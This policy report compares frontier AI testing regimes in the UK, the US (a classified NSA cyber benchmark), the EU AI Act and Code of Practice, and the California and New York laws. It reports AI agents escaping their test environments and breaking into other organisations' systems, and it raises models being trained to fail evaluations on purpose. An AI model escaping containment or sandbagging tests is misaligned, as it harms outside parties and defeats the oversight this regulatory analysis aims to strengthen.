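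The case for acting is that voluntary practice depends on goodwill, which can disappear quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI's access returned after 17 days, but the institute could not have forced the companies to restore it. Good practice at a few cooperative companies also helps only for a limited time. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

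British politicians have begun to consider legislation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, controls on training and internal use, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity.

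The argument for waiting is strong for test methods and pass marks, which change every few months, but much weaker for most of the committee's list. A regulator can demand access to a model, incident reports or complete logs before the science of evaluation is settled. Parliament could make those duties binding now and leave the test methods to guidance that the institutes revise as they learn.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another way to give best practice some force. AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. The scheme would not need a pass mark for models, because the certificate would cover the tester's competence and not the model's safety. Government buyers could then insist on certified testers. A developer could still legally refuse to give those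 testers access, but it would lose some sales.

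## The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409

Unlike Britain, the United States has an official capability threshold for AI models, but it is secret. It comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. A model that passes a classified test of such abilities becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then voluntarily let the government examine it before release.

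Trump had rejected an earlier version in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the earlier version would have given the government 90 days with each model. The final version allows 30. The White House AI adviser David Sacks welcomed the cut because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

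### From benchmark to label

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

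The officials must also determine the threshold for the label. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding which models have passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

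A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does.

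Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company cannot rely on it to challenge a label, and nobody can rely on it to sue a company that refuses a review.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". He is right about released models, which the NSA can test through the developer's ordinary service. But before release, the NSA depends on the developer to supply the model. Even after release, only the developer of a closed model can switch off its safeguards, and a test with them on may miss much of what the model can do.

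### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and staff briefed selected companies the next day. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks." Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. Officials from several offices take part in the review, during which the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

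The framework also limits employees' access during the review, but the reports don't make clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use for up to a month, unlike most rules about release. If the limit applies to government staff, it is only a precaution against leaks.

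"State-of-the-art" is a moving standard, and this may matter more as models improve. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was exceptional in April 2026. A year later, a model with the same ability might no longer count as state of the art, and so might fall outside the framework's definition, even though it could do as much damage to a badly protected hospital. A fixed threshold on the NSA's benchmark would still cover it.

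The framework excludes open-weight models. Developers cannot recall these models once they are public, so testing before release matters more for them than for closed models, which they trail by only months in cyber ability. However, Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants American open-source models to become a leading choice abroad. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), officials told companies that they might include open models later. Even then, a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

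It is unclear which companies have taken part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the August briefing, and Nolan reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement, but this does not show that any of them has submitted a model. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but named no participants. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating.

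The publicly known reviews came before the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. The White House's September request to put US reviews ahead of Britain's suggests that reviews were continuing, but does not show whether they took place under the new framework.

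### What follows from passing the threshold

The label places no duty on the developer, and even OpenAI's own Critical rating has stronger consequences. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* includes a comment from a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who asks for clear expectations about how companies will act on the findings before releasing a model further. Without such expectations, a developer could release a model the day after a government team discovers that it can break into hardened networks.

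The order gives the label one practical use. CISA is to help federal agencies, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals and community banks, obtain covered models for their own defence where appropriate. The threshold therefore identifies useful defensive tools as well as dangerous ones.

The government can restrict a model by other means. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions after working with Anthropic on security. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It released the model more widely on 9 July.

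*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps make the framework "voluntary" in name only. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its product has a strong reason to accept a review. Unlike the framework, an ordinary licence has conditions that an applicant can try to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also objects to de facto licensing and adds that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it.

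Officials took both steps before the framework was complete, and neither step required the label. The order therefore sets a threshold but attaches no penalty to it. The export controls did impose a penalty, but officials published no threshold for them. A developer can learn little from either about how much spending on safeguards would be enough.

### What secrecy protects

Officials have withheld several parts of the scheme, for which the reasons differ.

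| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Test tasks and methods | Classified under the order |
| Threshold for the label | Classified, shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Framework for government access | Not classified under the order, but unpublished |
| List of trusted partners | Unpublished, with no public criteria |

There are strong reasons to keep the tasks secret. If developers could see them, they could train models on the answers, as may have happened with ExploitBench. A realistic cyber benchmark might also contain working attacks on software that people still use, so publishing it could help attackers.

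These reasons apply much less to the threshold and the testing rules. A government could announce that it labels any model that takes over a secret network in 3 of 12 runs, without revealing anything about the network. A developer might then try to keep its model just below the threshold. The rule would have worked if the developer did this by removing real hacking ability. The developer could instead train the model to fail, but testers would need to detect that deception even if the threshold were secret.

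The reasons for secrecy apply least to the framework. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good grounds for classifying the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. The second reason is weak because governments routinely publish rules that they later revise.

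The undisclosed details of the test can determine whether a model receives the label. Under the hypothetical rule of at least 3 successes in 12 runs, a model with a true success rate of 20% would receive the label about 44% of the time, assuming independent runs. A model with a 30% rate would not receive it about 25% of the time. An outsider who knew the number of runs could calculate these error rates and argue for more testing. Currently, nobody outside can tell whether the NSA uses 12 runs or 1,200, or how much effort it puts into elicitation.

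Training a leading model takes a long time and is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand whether the model is likely to be covered. The order lets them ask about a particular model, which helps companies that already talk to the government. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the terms. Smaller and open-source developers also told Nolan that they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That would be strange, since the label marks a model as dangerous and the review does not certify anything.

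Public testing may be shrinking at the same time. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are correct, outsiders have lost one of the few official sources of results they could compare with a classified verdict.

Some critics are trying to obtain the framework through legal means. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. By September, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). If either the request or the lawsuit succeeds, it might reveal how the programme works, but the benchmark would probably stay classified.

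### Separating the examiner from the rule-maker

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A mistake in the test could go unnoticed, because nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch it. The Orange Book's evaluation centre was also part of the NSA, but vendors could read the criteria and argue about how evaluators applied them.

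The NSA also has an interest as a user of these models. Defense One cites reporting that the agency has used versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A lower threshold would bring more models into the scheme, which could give the NSA early access to more of them. This is a good reason for someone else to check the threshold, though it does not mean that the agency will set it dishonestly.

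The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work under long-term government agreements and already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cyber security. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not rely on developers for money, unlike the auditors that developers are to hire under the White House Accord. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government authorises cloud services.

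The proposal would deal with technical mistakes better than with the concentration of power. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds most of the centres' work, so an assessor might hesitate to contradict it. The agency could also overrule an assessor in secret. Requiring the NSA to give Congress written reasons whenever it did so would strengthen the check. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, although a centre could prepare and test the benchmark before any model arrived.

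The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This proposal would be easy to adopt because the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark. A hospital network or water company could check whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could use the criteria to dispute the decision.

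### The harm behind the threshold

An independent assessor can't check whether a test works until someone has decided what it should detect. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policymakers never settled this. Officials warned about biological weapons, cyberattacks and other kinds of "weaponization", but wrote rules about computing power because chips are easy to count. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, addressed such weapons and attacks but set its main threshold at 10^26 training operations.

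Gupta and Reddie think the rules were easy to abandon because none of them defined the harm they were meant to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on advanced chips and model weights. Within four months it said it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and diplomatic relations. That December the government allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Officials did not have to show that the danger had fallen before they relaxed the controls.

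Judging AI systems by compute can also miss dangerous ones. Gupta and Reddie point to small military models in Ukraine that run on modest hardware and are roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They would count an AI system as weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of such effects. They would also count a system that materially helps people achieve these effects, whatever its size.

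That criticism appeared five months before the order, which partly answers it by measuring hacking ability instead of computing power. But "advanced cyber capabilities" still describes a skill rather than a harm. The NSA might be concerned about a criminal shutting down a hospital, a foreign state entering military networks, or an AI agent spreading without human control. Each concern calls for a different test, because a criminal needs a tool that is easy to use, while a state already has experts and gains mainly from speed. The classified documents may specify one of these concerns, but officials could then change it without the public noticing.

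The proposed definition would not be enough for a rule either. It treats the ability to generate exploits for unknown flaws as weaponisation, whatever the developer intends, so it could cover every leading model by late 2026, and a regulator would still have to decide how much ability is too much. Gupta and Reddie's advice on benchmarks is more practical. They want documentation for each test that covers what it measures and its data, metrics, operating conditions and hardware. They would publish the test's construction and overall results with only narrow security redactions, and they would assign testing to CAISI, whose staff specialise in measurement, rather than to an intelligence agency.

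### Should a release require a licence?

The order's largest gap is that developers can refuse to take part, which a mandatory licence would prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme could also miss risks if its criteria are too narrow or its reviews too short. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a licensing system in which independent testers would examine a high-risk model, and a regulator would authorise its release only if the tests showed that the model and its safeguards were acceptably safe. Otherwise the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs too, as they approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

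Supporters can also argue that a licence would keep careful developers from losing ground to domestic rivals, because all American developers would have to meet the same condition. Anthropic loosened its promises partly because a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind. Only a handful of companies train such models, so the number of reviews would be manageable.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. At METR's estimated pace, the time horizon of leading models grows by about 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90. A one-month delay is therefore a modest handicap, but a three-month review could leave a model well behind its rivals by the time it reached customers.

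The James Madison Institute, which favours voluntary testing by CAISI, objects on political grounds, arguing that even a well-intentioned choke point will become a tool of power for later administrations. An official who can refuse a licence could use that power to punish a critic or to demand changes to a model's answers about politics. The June restrictions make this fear more credible, but they also weaken it as an argument against legislation. The government acted without a licensing law, so declining to pass one would not remove the choke point.

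Just Security explains that the president could not have created a general licence without an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a narrower power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

The available evidence supports the narrower power to impose temporary restrictions better than a power to license models. A regulator can grant a licence only after deciding that a model's safeguards are good enough, and tests of safeguards are still weak. It could base a temporary restriction on a demonstrated attack, which is much stronger evidence. Judges could examine the classified tasks in private, but a developer contesting the result would need to know at least the threshold, the number of runs and the tools the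 testers used.

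## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union requires developers to test AI models but doesn't license the models. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

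### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

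The legal test is a model's capability, and meeting the compute threshold only creates a presumption that the model passes that test. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can contest the classification, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must prove from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk.

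The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a smaller model. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, benchmark results and the number of users. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a designation by voting, by simple majority, to send the Commission an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission could therefore designate a small model because it had broken into a cyber range. But the annex doesn't specify a range or a score, so the developer could dispute whether the result was good enough evidence.

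Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion refers to systems, which are products built on models. A general-purpose model sold to the public therefore remains under the rules even if an army also uses it, though the army's own use is exempt. A developer that built a model only for a defence ministry would probably have no obligations to the Commission. If the police later adopted a military system, the Act would apply to that use.

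### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

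The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 competed with leading models of the time, but its training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The law firm Pinsent Masons discusses how DeepSeek's efficiency calls the threshold into question. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model could match a 10^25-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

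The threshold also doesn't reflect capability gained after training. Better supporting software or more computation per task can make the same model far more capable without changing its training compute.

The threshold is easier to defend as a way of deciding who must test. A regulator can't use a model's test results to decide whether its developer has to test it. The compute figure is available before any test score, and a model can't lower it by failing tests on purpose. Pinsent Masons points to the Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so developers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents 10^25 as an initial figure for capturing the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold or add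 benchmarks without a new law.

Missing a dangerous model is also worse than including a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and can contest the classification, but a dangerous model below it is covered only if the Commission notices and designates it, perhaps after release. The threshold is therefore a reasonable trigger for testing, provided that the Commission is willing to designate efficient models quickly.

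### What a signatory to the Code promises

Article 55(1) contains the four duties, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and securing the models both digitally and physically. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. Their statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show in another way that it does. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025.

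The chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025) requires signatories to write a safety framework much like the policies that several companies already had. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also say which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

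METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for signatories, shows how much the Code lets companies decide. Its sample cyber tier describes a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own, but METR tells developers that the Code does not prescribe this wording and that they can customise it. One company could set its tier at taking over a weakly defended network and another at defeating Zero Energy, and both tiers would be measurable. The AI Office could object that the second was too high, but it would have to argue about what counts as appropriate, because the Code provides no common scale.

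Before release, the signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It then gives the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision. The report must describe the evaluations and safeguards, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That requirement addresses a weakness in Anthropic's public reasoning about Mythos 5.2. However, the public may see only a summary of the report.

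On security, the signatory chooses a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects. The Code sets no minimum on RAND's scale, so a company could argue that it does not expect a serious attack by a state. The Code also doesn't specify how sophisticated an insider the company must be able to stop. Anthropic narrowed its own standard on this point in 2025. A company must use the specific controls the Code lists, such as encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them, or replace them with controls that achieve the same purpose.

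The security commitment lapses if anyone can download a more capable model, which is sensible because stealing the weaker model would then give an attacker little. But open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in cyber ability. If the gap were similar across other abilities, the Code could allow a developer to stop protecting a closed model's weights within a year of release.

Before release, signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception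 could matter a great deal in biology, where few outsiders have both the expertise and the secure facilities. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

Incident reports have the clearest deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring has more time to report. Under the Code, the days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests would not have counted toward the deadline.

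CSET thinks the chapter sets a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices". This is a fair description of its requirements for documentation and outside testing. Its effect on how much risk a company may take is less certain, because the company still writes the tiers. The Code limits this freedom by saying that signatories should often use "at least the state of the art" unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method. A company with weak tests would therefore have to explain why it didn't use better ones.

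### The safety case

The model report resembles a safety case, which OpenAI wants developers to produce before continuing some training runs. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not significantly increase the risk of a major cyberattack". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A reader can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on and what would follow if that evidence were wrong.

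The developer of a weak model can argue that the model can't do the harm, using failed attempts on a suitable range as evidence, with enough runs and thorough elicitation. OpenAI can't make this argument for GPT-6.2 Astra after the Zero Energy results. It has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using the ability, which requires different evidence.

GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% shows how hard that argument is to make. If an attacker tried 20 jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 83% of the time. Besides refusals, a safety case would need evidence that OpenAI notices repeated attempts and closes the account before the attacker gets enough help to do damage.

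Safety cases suit a field that changes quickly because the regulator doesn't have to choose the test in advance. The company must also show that its model is acceptably safe, so missing evidence counts against the company. The danger is that people who want to release a product will write an argument that it is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that those preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

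A regulator that reads the safety case critically can reduce this danger. In some industries, such as offshore oil in Britain, an operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts its safety case. Under the AI Act, the AI Office receives the model report around the time of release and can challenge it, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply.

### Why the European standards are missing

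The Code is meant to be temporary. Under Articles 40 and 55, a developer that follows a harmonised standard would be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code helps a developer show that it complies, but doesn't create this presumption. In a dispute with a standard in place, the Commission would have to show that the developer had not followed the standard or that the standard did not cover the problem.

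No harmonised standard yet covers the Article 55 duties. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but not for general-purpose models. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. They work by consensus among national delegations, with rounds of public comment and voting, and the Commission must check each standard before it takes legal effect. The standards bodies also had to start before researchers agreed on how to test many of the properties in the law.

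Standards for general-purpose models would go through the same procedure, but their subject changes faster. El Filali and Bedar cite advice that a benchmark on which the best model scores 80% at launch is already obsolete, and that a useful one should start between 0.1% and 10%. A committee that took three years to agree on a benchmark would probably publish an obsolete one. It could more usefully standardise how testers keep records, reserve unseen questions and check elicitation, much of which NAAIMES has already described. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself.

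The delays led to later deadlines for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus tied the later dates to the readiness of standards. The version in force since July 2026 has fixed dates. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

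### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, though a ban on selling its best model in Europe might cost it more.

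The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets detailed rules for testing. The Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including any access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would help keep test questions secret so that the developer could not train its next model on them.

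The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, taking into account any contracts they have had with developers in the previous twelve months. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. This power is similar to the temporary one that the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider. Before any fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and can ask to see the evidence.

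On its help page for the Act, the European Commission calls technical "compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, found the Commission's approach before August very cooperative.

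The first serious test of these rules concerns incidents in summer 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the office then asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

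By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

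Any case would face a legal obstacle because the incidents happened during testing. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that, under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside one. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risks throughout development, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's scope.

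The Commission would have a stronger case if a model was already on sale in Europe when it was tested, because the exclusion covers only work before that point. It could also argue that an escape during testing revealed a flaw in the risk assessment of a model that the company later released. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act will barely apply to the period in which AISI thinks risks increasingly emerge.

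Capacity is the other constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

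Running the tests need not be expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, twelve attempts on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000. But the AI Office would also need people who can build new ranges before the old ones become too easy for models.

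## State laws in California and New York that bind developers to their own plans

California and New York leave more to the developer than the EU does. Both states require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, and fine them for breaking it. Neither state sets a capability threshold or names a test. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California's reasoning was to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation, without freezing a technology that matters to science and the economy.

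### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

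| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who needs a plan | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What the plan must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
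| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred, with the same 24-hour rule |
| Who receives routine reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
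| Who can sue under the law | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The ten subjects include how the developer sets capability thresholds, which safeguards follow, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The plan needs to cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

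Developers that pass the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million don't need a plan. They must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. However, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes only large developers, and New York's equivalent has the same limit. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a fine under either provision.

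Compliance is hard to check because neither law requires an outside audit. California protects employees who report violations, which gives the state one way to learn of them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from the final version of its law. But New York's new office can write more detailed rules, and large developers will pay its running costs. Both laws could lose much of their effect if Congress overrides them.

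### A vague threshold and a rewritten plan

Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that gives attackers "a significant advantage against hardened networks". Its next model takes over AISI's Zero Energy range in every run, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The company breaks the law by failing to keep its promise, not by building a model that reaches the threshold. Because the promise covers only models that reach the threshold, the attorney general must prove that this one did. The company can answer that the range has no defenders and so isn't a hardened network. A judge might read the ambiguous words against the company that wrote them, as courts sometimes do with contracts, but judges are often reluctant to impose penalties based on unclear wording.

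The attorney general could argue instead that the plan was too vague to comply with the law. This would be hard in California, where a company only has to describe how it "approaches" thresholds. The argument would be stronger in New York, where the law includes the words "in detail", and the state's new office might write rules on how much detail is enough.

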